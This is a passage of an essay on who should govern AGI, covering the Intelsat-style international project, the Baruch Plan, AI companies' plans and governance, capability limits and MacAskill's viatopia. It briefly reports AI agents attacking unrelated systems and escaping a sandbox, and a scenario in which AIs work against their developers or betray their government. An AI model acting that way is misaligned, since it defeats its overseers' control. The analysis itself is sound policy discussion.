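The world-government note tentatively recommends that governments rather than companies lead the first AGI project, and that several democracies share control so that the others can resist if one turns authoritarian. Votes should be weighted, with the weights fixed in advance. If votes followed population, a country might seize power after AGI by creating millions of digital citizens. With one vote per country, about a hundred small states would each have at least a hundred times America's voting power per person. Fixed weights go out of date, though. If a member's population grew tenfold, each citizen's share of the vote would fall to a tenth of what it was.

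I find the case for leaving out most of humanity less convincing. Forethought reasons that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while including everyone else adds only one or two more. That makes sense if representation is meant to collect a wide range of moral views. But people also want votes to protect themselves, and diverse opinions in Canada don't protect a Nigerian who has no say over the project. The more practical argument for exclusion is that the United States wouldn't join a global democracy, and pushing for one might lead it to go ahead alone.

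Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a detailed plan, including a draft treaty, modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argued that Intelsat is a better model than the Manhattan Project or CERN because AGI will probably have mostly commercial uses. In "Intelsat for AGI", the United States and eight allies would be the founding members. They would hire one or more AI companies to do the work and forbid other training runs above 10^27 operations, a thousand times MAGIC's limit, without the project's approval. China could not be a founding member but could buy in later.

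Voting power follows ownership. The United States gets 52% of the equity, and the other founders get 15% between them. Countries in good standing share 10%, and the remaining 23% is for sale to other countries, companies and individuals. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions, such as those on the AI's constitution, its deployment or treaty amendments, need two-thirds.

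But only countries can vote, so every share a company buys raises America's portion of the votes. The table assumes that non-voting shares don't count towards the total. The draft is unclear about whether the reserved 10% carries votes, so the table shows both cases.

| Who buys the 23% | US votes if the reserved 10% counts | US votes if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Countries buy all of it | 52% | 58% |
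| Countries and companies buy half each | 59% | 66% |
| Companies buy all of it | 68% | 78% |

If companies bought nearly everything on offer, the United States would have two-thirds of the votes and could write the AI's constitution by itself. In Forethought's summary of the proposal, major decisions also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, so with nine founders the United States would have to persuade five others. But the draft treaty text leaves that rule out and requires only two-thirds of the vote. Forethought warns that many specifics are probably wrong, and adding a sentence would fix this one, but the omission matters because the document may become a constitution for the world.

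Other safeguards are physical. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, which nobody could use unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* extends the idea to a central body for computing power, giving every participating state the means to monitor and halt dangerous work anywhere. Such switches protect members only until somebody trains a new model or builds a data centre without them. Governments would have to use the switches early, on uncertain evidence, against their most powerful ally.

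The arrangement is meant to be temporary. The members would agree on a permanent one within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner, because people should be able to design something better once they have thought longer and have AGI to help them. Intelsat also replaced interim agreements with permanent ones. Under the interim agreements of 1964, an American company held about 61% of the shares. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped any member's vote at 40%.

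This precedent is encouraging because the leading country gave up its majority. But the United States needed other countries' ground stations and customers as much in 1973 as in 1964. Five years after building AGI, it might not need its partners for anything. It could also veto any replacement, because amendments require two-thirds, and the draft has no default rule if the deadline passes without a deal. I expect the interim votes would become permanent unless the partners could still cut off something the United States wanted.

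### The Baruch Plan

Governments once seriously discussed giving a dangerous technology to a single international owner. In March 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson, the American under-secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, proposed an Atomic Development Authority. It would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. The committee didn't trust inspection alone, because a peaceful plant can look much like one for weapons. If the authority alone could run such plants, any national plant would be a violation, and inspectors wouldn't have to guess what it was for. An exclusive AI project would have the same advantage, since any other very large training run would break the rules whatever its purpose.

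The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American version to the UN that June, adding a condition that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a country that broke the agreement. The United States would keep its bombs until the system of control was working. Five days later Andrei Gromyko put forward the Soviet alternative, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones. He refused to give up the veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviets tested their own bomb in August 1949.

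The veto got most of the attention, but Acheson thought the clause on punishment added little, because no voting rule could make a great power submit without a war. The order of the steps probably did more damage. Moscow would have had to admit inspectors and stop its own programme while America still had the only bombs, and America's friends would have had a majority in the authority in charge. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb and may have refused any terms. The Americans also tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll during the talks, which probably made agreement harder.

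Nobody has superintelligence yet, so a treaty today wouldn't require anyone to hand it over. In that respect the timing is better than in 1946. But to join a project that began with Americans holding 52% of the votes and a promise to renegotiate after AGI, China would have to accept much the same order of steps that the Soviet Union rejected.

### Where governments have got to

Official efforts are much more modest. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. Neither can conduct inspections or make binding decisions. On 23 November 2026, Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Independent oversight could mean anything from a panel that writes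 reports to an agency with its own inspectors, and who holds authority would depend heavily on which form it took.

Two weeks earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) describes the signatories' promises to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", with no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Without a permanent body to decide when testing is appropriate, the companies that signed will presumably decide for themselves. Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to get the UN framework written.

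## Races led by safety-minded companies: what happens if the right company wins

Until governments create an agency with real powers, the leading AI companies will mostly decide for themselves what to build and when. Some of their founders consider this a reason to take part. They argue that if powerful AI is coming anyway, careful developers should build it first, because leaders can set standards that others copy and can use early systems for safety research. This strategy is much further along than any treaty. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 to put more weight on safety, and by September 2026 it was "currently winning that AI race", according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) by Karpf, a critic of the company.

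### Why a careful company would join a race

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) argued that safety researchers need access to the most capable models, because some dangers and some safety methods appear only in large ones. It also said that if alignment turned out to be practically unsolvable, Anthropic's job would be to collect the evidence and warn the world's institutions so that they could stop dangerous development.

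Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, gave a fuller version in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants a "Race to the Top", in which responsible companies attract better staff and their rivals copy them. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. There is some public evidence for this effect. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more capable models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within a year.

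So Anthropic doesn't strictly need to win, as long as it matters enough for others to copy it. But Amodei accepts that the strategy works better from the front and that being in front speeds up the whole field. Whether joining the race lowers the overall risk depends on numbers nobody knows. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a careless company leads and 10% if a careful one does. A careful company that enters with a 40% chance of leading cuts the overall risk from 20% to 16%. But if the extra competition leaves everyone less time for safety work and raises both risks by a quarter, to 25% and 12.5%, the overall risk is back at 20%. It would be lower if rivals copied the careful company and higher if the race sped up further.

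*The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) attacks the premise that superintelligence is inevitable and that only the people building it can keep everyone safe. This premise is partly self-fulfilling. Each company can truthfully say that the others would continue if it stopped, but they would continue partly because they all say this. That is a good argument for rules that bind all of them, though it doesn't settle what a single company should do while no such rules exist.

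### What the companies say about life afterwards

The companies have written a lot about the benefits of success. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, and he had similar hopes for mental health and poverty. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he described the earlier essay as "the dream of a civilization that had made it through to adulthood". The 2024 essay was much vaguer about the economy. He expected the present economic system to stop making sense eventually, mentioned a universal basic income as part of the answer, and left the rest to a broad public discussion.

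In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI likewise hoped that the benefits of AGI, access to it and its governance would be widely and fairly shared, and called for a global conversation about how. A few months later, according to The Decoder, its leaders wrote that people should democratically set the limits and goals of such systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, repeated the point in *Our principles* (2026), writing that he preferred a future in which people hold power in a decentralised way to one in which a handful of companies hold it. But he did not name a body that would make the decisions.

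OpenAI has become more specific about money. Its 13-page policy paper from April 2026 suggested taxing AI profits, creating a wealth fund and moving to a four-day week, according to The Rundown AI's *Sam Altman's new 'social contract' for AI*. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune (2026) that the paper was a real improvement on earlier documents, which were "even more floaty and high-level". A wealth fund would settle who gets some of the income from a superintelligence, but not who gives it orders.

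In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) argues that rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who could refuse to cooperate. Once machines do the fighting and the paperwork and data centres supply the revenue, he argues, a government may not need anyone's consent, even if people still vote. He wants a balance of power in which no small group can dominate the rest. Ball works on a new OpenAI team that studies how to restructure free societies for advanced AI, though he speaks for himself and not the company. He admits that the team has more questions than answers about how to achieve such a balance.

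In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model not to help any group seize illegitimate power, explicitly including Anthropic. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such a seizure has traditionally required, and whose refusal could stop it. This could stop a rogue executive if the training worked. It offers less protection against the company as a whole, because the company writes the constitution and trains the next model on it.

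The companies have also said a little about when they would give up the lead. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. OpenAI and Anthropic have each arguably been in that position relative to the other, and neither has stopped competing. Altman's 2026 principles do not repeat the promise, although he expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI projects before going further. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Each company would judge whether its own condition had been met, and would lose a great deal of money by deciding that it had.

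### A coalition of democracies

*Machines of Loving Grace* makes one proposal about who should hold power. Amodei suggested that a coalition of democracies secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly and deny chips and chipmaking equipment to its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and share the benefits of AI with a growing number of countries in return for their support. Eventually its remaining adversaries would be better off if they stopped competing. The democracies might turn a temporary lead into a durable one, which he called an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

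The idea has lasted. His June 2026 essay, according to saanyaojha's *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, proposed a coalition to coordinate chip access, export controls, safety standards and the defensive use of AI. It also proposed limits on governments' domestic use of AI, such as restrictions on autonomous weapons. In a paper about 2028, Anthropic wrote that democracies must lead to be able to shape the rules and norms for AI.

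This comes closer to describing an end state than anything else in the companies' texts, since it specifies which countries should lead and offers their rivals a bargain. It is less clear how the coalition would make decisions or what it would do if a member stopped being a democracy. If that member were the United States, the others would have helped arm the government they most needed to restrain. A company can be right to limit how its models are used and still fail to persuade its own government. Early in 2026 Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon because it would not let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

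Critics often object that the coalition would frighten its rivals into desperate action. The Decoder calls the idea "Cold War logic in AI clothing", and The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the assumption that whoever reaches AGI first wins everything. A rival that shares this assumption has a reason to attack before the coalition reaches AGI, which is the danger of war that Katzke and Futerman saw in a race to superintelligence. The physicist Max Tegmark objected in 2024 that the coalition would be racing to build something it couldn't control, in which case it wouldn't matter which side finished first.

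Amodei has a serious answer to part of this, which is that an autocracy with the best AI might make its rule permanent, and a democracy that fell behind would have little to bargain with. A lead in chips may also be needed to persuade China to discuss verification at all. But a lead is useful in negotiations only if whoever holds it is willing to trade some of it away, which is hard to reconcile with wanting it to last forever.

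What followed the original 1991 is not very encouraging either. Western democracies had unrivalled military power for perhaps two decades and used it to overthrow the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq within weeks, but it didn't help them much with what came next. Meanwhile, Russia recovered enough to invade Georgia in 2008 and annex Crimea in 2014.

By September 2026 Amodei was asking for more cooperation. The third step of his plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) is for democracies to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, while taking the problems of verification seriously. In November he repeated the proposal, welcomed a new US-Chinese hotline for reporting incidents and said the United States should keep its export controls. China would be both a partner in safety and a competitor to be held back. The two roles can coexist for a while, as they did in Soviet-American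 arms control, but China would presumably want to know when the controls would end. A schedule for lifting them as inspections succeeded would give China a reason to admit the inspectors.

### A checklist with nothing in its last chapter

Sam Bowman, who leads a technical safety group at Anthropic, wrote the most practical account of what a company would have to do, *The Checklist* (2024). It is his personal view, and he warns that most of his colleagues would disagree with some of it. He divides the work into three chapters by how capable the company's best models are. In the first, the models cannot yet replace remote workers, in the second they can, and in the third they are broadly superhuman.

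The first chapter has 19 goals. Bowman wants Anthropic to stay close to the frontier, because a company that falls behind loses most of its chance to contribute. He also wants it to learn to get useful research out of AIs it doesn't fully trust, protect its models from theft and be able to pause if making the models safe proves very hard. Its safety policy should pass what he calls the LeCun Test, named after Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks fears of AI takeover are overblown. A policy passes if it would keep people safe even if another company adopted it and put a sceptic in charge, or would at least make any failure obvious.

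Chapter 2 lists six goals. By the end of it, Anthropic must have "fully, perfectly solved" the core problems of alignment, or something nearly as hard, with AI systems doing much of the research. Chapter 3 lists no goals. Bowman hopes that governments will by then be so involved that Anthropic has few big decisions left to make. If it still has some, it should mainly aim to pass them to institutions with the democratic legitimacy and wisdom to make them, "potentially including ones that are still yet to be created".

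That is a decent aim, and a technical researcher is hardly the right person to design the institutions. But someone has to create them before Anthropic can hand anything over to them, and there may not be much time. Bowman thinks substantially superhuman AI could arrive a few months or years after AI that can replace remote workers. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in July 1957, about three and a half years after Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953, and it began with much weaker powers than a body in charge of superintelligence would need. If the gap between the two kinds of AI is only a year, Anthropic would have to hand over to whatever already exists, which in practice probably means the US government.

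*The Checklist* has a similar gap much earlier. Bowman would like respected outside organisations to judge whether a model is safe enough to release, and he considers their absence the most urgent safety problem that Anthropic can't directly fix. Anthropic can't create these organisations itself because they must be independent of the companies they judge. Amodei's promise in September 2026 to give outside evaluators employee-like access is a step towards such outside judgement. Under Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, evaluators from several organisations would check the company's safety practices, report incidents and track how much of its AI research AI now does. This would equip them well to observe and report, but to judge releases they would also need the power to stop one.

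### Ten people and a superintelligence

AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published before Plan A, shows what can happen if the technical work succeeds but nobody has prepared for anything beyond it. It has two endings. In one, the race continues and AIs kill everyone. In the other, a fictional American company called OpenBrain discovers that its best AI is working against it, and an oversight committee of company executives and government officials decides to slow down. They shut off the dangerous AI, bring in outside researchers and train new models whose reasoning people can read. In 2028 the company has superintelligent AIs that do as they are told.

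The AIs do as the committee tells them. The committee was formed to manage a crisis at one company, and nobody elected it to run the world. Its members realise that any of them who gained sole control of the AIs could probably take over the country, and then most of the planet, but they mostly behave well. The AIs strike a deal with China's AI, which betrays its own government. In the following years people become rich, China becomes a democracy and humanity starts to settle space. Near the end, the scenario raises the question of whether the committee really gave up control or kept a hidden way back in, and leaves it open.

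The authors said this ending was not a recommendation, and their later Plan A spreads control over the AIs of several countries. It is still a useful example because the alignment problem is solved in it, so the remaining uncertainty is about people. Suppose the committee has ten members and each has a 2% chance per year of trying to seize control. The chance that at least one tries within ten years is about 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). The other nine might stop the attempt, particularly if every member can see every order to the AIs. But an arrangement that relies on stopping an attempt or two per decade isn't very stable, and the public would have no part in it.

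Amodei seems aware of the danger. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he lists AI companies among those who might use AI to seize power, and says this is awkward to write as the head of one.

### Trustees, founders and a foundation

The real committees would be the boards of a few companies, so it matters who appoints them. Anthropic described its arrangements in a securities filing on 26 October 2026, before selling shares to the public. According to Fortune's account of the filing, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. On almost everything else, a single share that the seven co-founders hold through a company carries 50.1% of the vote.

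The founders can give away the 80% of their equity they have pledged without losing this vote. They lose it only if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days, so four could leave and the other three would keep control. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended.

This structure protects both cautious and reckless decisions, because shareholders couldn't vote out the directors for delaying a model by a year or for moving too fast. The main check is the trustees, who could replace directors who abandoned the company's mission. Bowman describes the board, with the trust's support, as the last of three lines of defence, responsible for signing off on the release of new frontier models. He expects it to decide sensibly but worries that outsiders have no way to see that it has.

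OpenAI reorganised itself in October 2025. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of the for-profit company, and it held about a quarter of the shares at the time. The Foundation's safety committee can stop a release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted that the company's directors consider only its mission, not shareholders' earnings, when deciding on safety and security. State officials can therefore enforce part of the arrangement, at least on paper.

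In November 2023, OpenAI's staff turned out to have more power than its board. The nonprofit board, which had full legal authority, dismissed Altman. Within days nearly all of the roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was reinstated five days after his dismissal. Ball's argument about soldiers applies here too. If AIs do most of a laboratory's work, employees gain much less power by threatening to quit, whether they want to save a chief executive or to stop one. Amodei says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models already write most of the code at major AI companies.

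Both structures are about running a company, but neither was designed for one that could defeat an army. If a director commanded a superintelligence, a trustee might be unable to replace that director, even with the authority to do so.

### Limits that move

In the autumn of 2026 the leading companies became more willing to slow down. Amodei's reasons were that AI had been speeding up AI research since the summer and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He thought an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models that September after an agent escaped a training sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it.

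On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all leading laboratories agree on limits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before passing each limit, a laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. Altman and Brockman also wrote that even if people built a perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", as quoted in Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026). This is notable because most AI company plans treat alignment as the final goal.

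They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed this the week before and published OpenAI's scores. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he listed three drawbacks. Perplexity reflects only the first stage of training, so it misses what models gain from reinforcement learning, in which they practise tasks and are rewarded for doing them well. Companies could also change the score by altering the training data or the format of the test. Finally, a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. oaoage's Japanese summary, *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives some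 of Kaplan's examples.

| Model | Loss after the first stage of training | General capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four but is much less capable than o3. A limit of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Kaplan would combine several measures, including how well a model can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

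His criticism of the measure is convincing, but a better measure would still leave open what happens when a laboratory reaches a limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI's post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The post says that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but not how to decide. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls all this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He is about right if each laboratory judges its own safeguards, but too harsh if an outsider judges them, since a laboratory could then wait at a limit for years.

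Kaplan's stated purpose is to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He describes Pachocki's milestone for passing a limit as the ability to understand and monitor what AIs do. This milestone determines when each stop can end, but not which humans do the overseeing or whether there is a final limit.

The proposal would also undermine the companies' original strategy, which relied on the right one winning. The leader would reach a limit first and have to wait while the others caught up. When the limit rose, they would all start again from the same point. A careful company would therefore lose its lead at the first serious stop, and the race would then be closer. But no single company would be far enough ahead to dominate the rest, which is much like the balance of power Ball wants. The companies might reasonably accept that trade.

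Karpf objects to letting the industry set its own pace, especially if the leading company sets it. Amodei partly agrees, since he now wants Congress to require audits and outside evaluators and to set speed limits on self-improving AI. Under such a law, officials whom voters can remove would be responsible for the limits.

### No mandate to design society

The companies have a good reason for writing so little about institutions. Nobody elected them, and everybody else would rightly be alarmed if the people who stood to gain most drafted a complete constitution for the world. *The Checklist* says Anthropic lacks "the expertise or the authority or the legitimacy" to act alone on problems that affect all of society. Ball writes that no company or group of companies should determine the basic architecture of human society. According to SiliconANGLE, Altman has said that social choices should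 steer AI, rather than what some companies want.

The defence would be stronger if the companies stayed out of politics. Calvin also pointed out to Fortune that OpenAI executives had helped lead lobbying by Leading the Future, a political group that favours industry-friendly rules. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports stricter safety rules. Both companies are already trying to influence which institutions will exist, and they could be more open about what they want those institutions to become.

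Their silence also leaves other people guessing. In late November Amodei denied that he or Anthropic wants humanity to hand control of its future to AI. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, replied that readers could reasonably infer that they do from Amodei's writing and from the more explicit statements of other Anthropic leaders. Whoever is right, the company's many essays should make clear whether it plans for humans to stay in charge.

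A company can describe its own conduct without designing a society for everyone else. It could publish who may give orders to its most capable model, which government orders it would refuse, and what event would make it hand the model over, and to whom. Amodei takes his idea of embedded evaluators from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside the staff. Banking also offers a precedent for this kind of disclosure. Since the 2008 financial crisis, American law has required the largest banks to write "living wills" explaining how they could fail without bringing down the economy. In 2016 regulators found that the plans of five of the eight biggest banks were not credible, and those banks had to revise them. An AI company could write a similar plan for what it would do if it succeeded, and a regulator could require it to revise the plan.

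## Proposals that start from the destination: viatopia and the long reflection

A living will would cover one company. Some philosophers start by asking what state the whole world should be in once the danger has passed. They mostly want a society that has not yet made its biggest decisions.

### Safety first, then a long think

Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) proposes a three-step strategy for humanity. The first step is to reach existential security, which Katzke and Bullock later made the goal of AI governance. The second is the long reflection, in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, works out what kind of future would be best. The third is to build that future. Ord doesn't expect everybody to stop work and do philosophy, or to settle every question. People only need to be confident about the broad aim before they take an irreversible step, such as altering human nature.

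If humanity could last for millions of years, it would lose little by spending a few centuries thinking. But somebody would have to stop everyone else from taking irreversible steps in the meantime. The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that this would take something like a world government, which might never want to end the reflection. The long reflection is meant to be temporary, but Ord doesn't say who could end it.

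William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, used to promote the long reflection alongside Ord. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he proposes a broader goal called viatopia, an intermediate society "on track for a near-best future, whatever that might look like". The long reflection would be one kind of viatopia, but MacAskill no longer insists that the reflection be long, because superintelligent advisers might do the thinking quickly.

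MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue in *Beyond existential risk* that values, institutions and the distribution of power can become locked in even if humanity survives. This is a problem for Ord's sequence, because whoever makes the world safe may settle many of the questions the reflection was supposed to answer.

### What would count as a viatopia

MacAskill borrows John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", such as health and freedom of thought, which people want whatever else they want. A society might have primary goods too, and MacAskill suggests material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade, and very low catastrophic risk. He adds conditions that would help a society choose its direction. It should keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, let better arguments win over time, and make decisions in ways that help people get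 what they value. It should also be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these conditions. He calls the list provisional.

The newsletter version of the essay, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, gives an exact threshold. A society qualifies if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome", meaning the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If extinction counts as zero, a society with a 55% chance of the best feasible outcome and a 45% chance of extinction would qualify, but one certain to reach an outcome 40% as good as the best feasible one would not.

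Few people would call the first of these a good place to stop and think. MacAskill's list is stricter than his formula because it requires very low catastrophic risk. His version for people who doubt that value can be measured in numbers is also stricter, since it requires a very high chance of a near-best future and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one. A plan that aimed at viatopia would do better to use the list or this second version than the formula.

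### Why neither utopia nor one problem at a time

MacAskill complains that "almost no one" has offered a positive vision of what follows superintelligence. He notes partial exceptions, including Nick Bostrom's writing on how life could have meaning once machines do all the work. *Positive visions for AI*, a forum essay, gives some reasons why such visions are rare. Early AI safety enthusiasts talked about colonising the universe, but as AI got closer, people who expected extinction concentrated on preventing it, people in policy avoided anything that sounded like science fiction, and researchers turned to concrete experiments.

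The complaint was fairer in January 2026 than it is now. *AI 2040* came out in July, and in September Google DeepMind's new institute published Cave's essay *Principles for a New Utopianism* (2026), which argues that averting apocalypse is not enough.

MacAskill doesn't want a utopia, though, because every generation has been confident about the perfect society and its descendants have found the result repellent. He sees no reason to expect ours to do better. He also rejects what the futurist Kevin Kelly calls protopianism, which means solving the most urgent problems one by one. Superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once, and somebody would have to rank them. A government that looked only at today's suffering might rush to build AI that cures diseases and accept a higher risk of a permanent dictatorship. He compares humanity to adventurers lost in the wilderness, who should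 climb to higher ground before choosing a path.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed MacAskill for 80,000 Hours in April 2026, pointed out that a protopian could favour caution, since the chance that AI might kill everyone soon is also an urgent problem. MacAskill answered that such risks are harder to evaluate than poverty or disease, and that protopianism gives no way to tell which matters more. Wiblin also asked whether viatopia was slightly vacuous, since it amounts to advice to get somewhere from which you can reach somewhere good. MacAskill conceded that it was "deliberately a framework concept", meant to organise people's thinking.

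### Putting the six questions to viatopia

MacAskill introduced the essay as the first of a series. In June 2026, Forethought's *William MacAskill* page listed no second essay on viatopia, but it did list a series on an international AGI project, which includes the "Intelsat for AGI" plan. The closest thing to a route to viatopia is Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), which he wrote before the viatopia essay and describes as a set of ideas that nobody has vetted deeply.

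| Question | The viatopia essay | MacAskill's other proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds authority? | Nobody named | Power spread widely; perhaps several democracies running one AGI project |
| How do the parties settle disagreements? | Deliberation in which better arguments win | Weighted votes in the project; bargains between groups with different values |
| Who enforces the rules, and with what? | Nobody named | The project controls the largest training runs; no enforcer for the bargains |
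| What keeps it in place? | "Sufficient stability" | AIs that obey the law and refuse to help with coups; several suppliers of military AI |
| When does it end, and who decides? | No test | Laws that expire unless someone renews them |
| What if an assumption fails? | Other futures remain possible | Temporary rules can lapse |

So the essay gives criteria but doesn't specify the institutions that would meet them. In the interview, MacAskill mostly left open how widely to distribute power, whether AIs and future generations should have some of it, when to make the big decisions, and whether to make them by votes or by auctions. He said the questions mattered more than his answers, which keep changing.

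He does firmly prefer spreading power. Any single ruler probably has mistaken moral views, and the people who fight their way to absolute power tend to be much worse than average. Once there, they stop hearing from anyone who disagrees with them. He accepts that some people who worry about extinction want power concentrated instead, because a single strong authority might be the safest way through if dozens of groups could each build a deadly pathogen or a misaligned superintelligence. Viatopia requires both widely shared power and very low risk, so somebody would have to police many powerful groups without dominating them. The essay has least to offer on this question of enforcement.

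MacAskill's favoured route to a near-best future relies on trade. Suppose one group cares mostly about preserving the Earth and another wants as many happy lives as possible. The first could look after this part of the galaxy while the second settled distant stars, and both might get 99.99% of what they wanted. Trade works less well between two groups that both want as much of the universe as they can get but disagree about what happiness is. If they have equal resources and split the universe, each gets half of what it wants. A hybrid kind of life would improve on this only if both groups considered it more than half as good as their own ideal, and MacAskill guesses such hybrids are rare.

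His biggest worry about the arrangement is extortion. If people who hate factory farming can pay farmers to stop, someone may open a horrible farm just to be paid to close it. A system of moral trade would therefore need a court that could tell a sincere preference from a threat, and a way to enforce the court's rulings against parties with their own superintelligences.

### Popper's case against the blueprint

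The philosopher Karl Popper attacked designs for whole societies in a 1940 lecture, *Ideal and Reality in Society*, which leontrolski (2022) reprints in *Karl Popper on rewrites*. He was answering the argument that rational action needs an aim, so a rational politician must have a blueprint of the ideal state before acting. The argument for a theory of victory is a little like this one.

Popper thought the reasoning was attractive but dangerous. He argued that rebuilding an entire society requires strong central rule by a few people and causes years of hardship, so the rulers learn to ignore complaints. In suppressing the unreasonable complaints they also suppress the reasonable ones, so they can't find out whether the plan is working. The work also outlasts the people who started it. Their successors may want a different ideal, and the steps already taken may have led away from it.

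Popper's main objection is that people learn how institutions work by changing one at a time and seeing what goes wrong. An engineer can design a complete machine in advance only because earlier engineers already made the mistakes. Popper wanted politicians to fight the worst evils instead, partly because people agree about misery more easily than about perfection. Séb Krier's objection that Plan A leaves too little room for trial and error belongs to the same tradition.

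The history of utopian movements supports Popper, as MacAskill concedes when he mentions their atrocities and drift towards totalitarianism. But part of that history also supports planning. Jacobin's *Utopia Is a Promise Worth Fighting For* (2026) recalls that Karl Marx mocked utopians for writing recipes for the cookshops of the future. His Russian followers took power in 1917 knowing what they wanted to abolish but much less about how to run an economy afterwards. Popper later cited Lenin's admission that the socialist textbooks had nothing on the subject. The Bolsheviks improvised, seized grain from the peasants, and in 1921, with the economy in ruins, brought back private trade. They had a vivid picture of the final society but almost no institutions for getting there, which is close to the worst combination.

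Popper also accepted blueprints for single institutions, such as health insurance and arbitration courts. In 1940 he called institutions to prevent armed aggression between states "not even a very difficult problem". A court for disputes between Washington and Beijing over training runs would be the kind of institution he approved of. Most of the six questions could be answered with proposals of about that scope.

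Popper's piecemeal reform works because its mistakes are small and can be repaired, a condition that AI may not meet. Nobody could repair a takeover by a misaligned superintelligence. This doesn't strengthen the case for utopian planning, since a utopian knows even less about a world with superintelligence than about an ordinary one. But it gives a follower of Popper a reason to slow AI down and to oppose anything irreversible, and on those points he would agree with MacAskill.

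### Could markets do the job?

One reader of MacAskill's essay proposed that markets already are the path to viatopia, because they let a future emerge without anyone designing it. Governments would prevent any single owner from controlling superintelligence, tax harmful side effects, and otherwise leave markets alone. The reader cited the theorems of welfare economics, under which competitive markets without such failures use resources efficiently.

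Another reader replied that efficiency is a weak standard. Economists call an outcome efficient if nobody can gain without somebody else losing, so a world in which one person owns everything and eight billion are miserable can be efficient. According to a second theorem, markets can reach any efficient outcome, including a good one, but only after a suitable redistribution of wealth, which may have to be enormous. The first reader largely agreed and suggested that existing tax and welfare systems might scale up.

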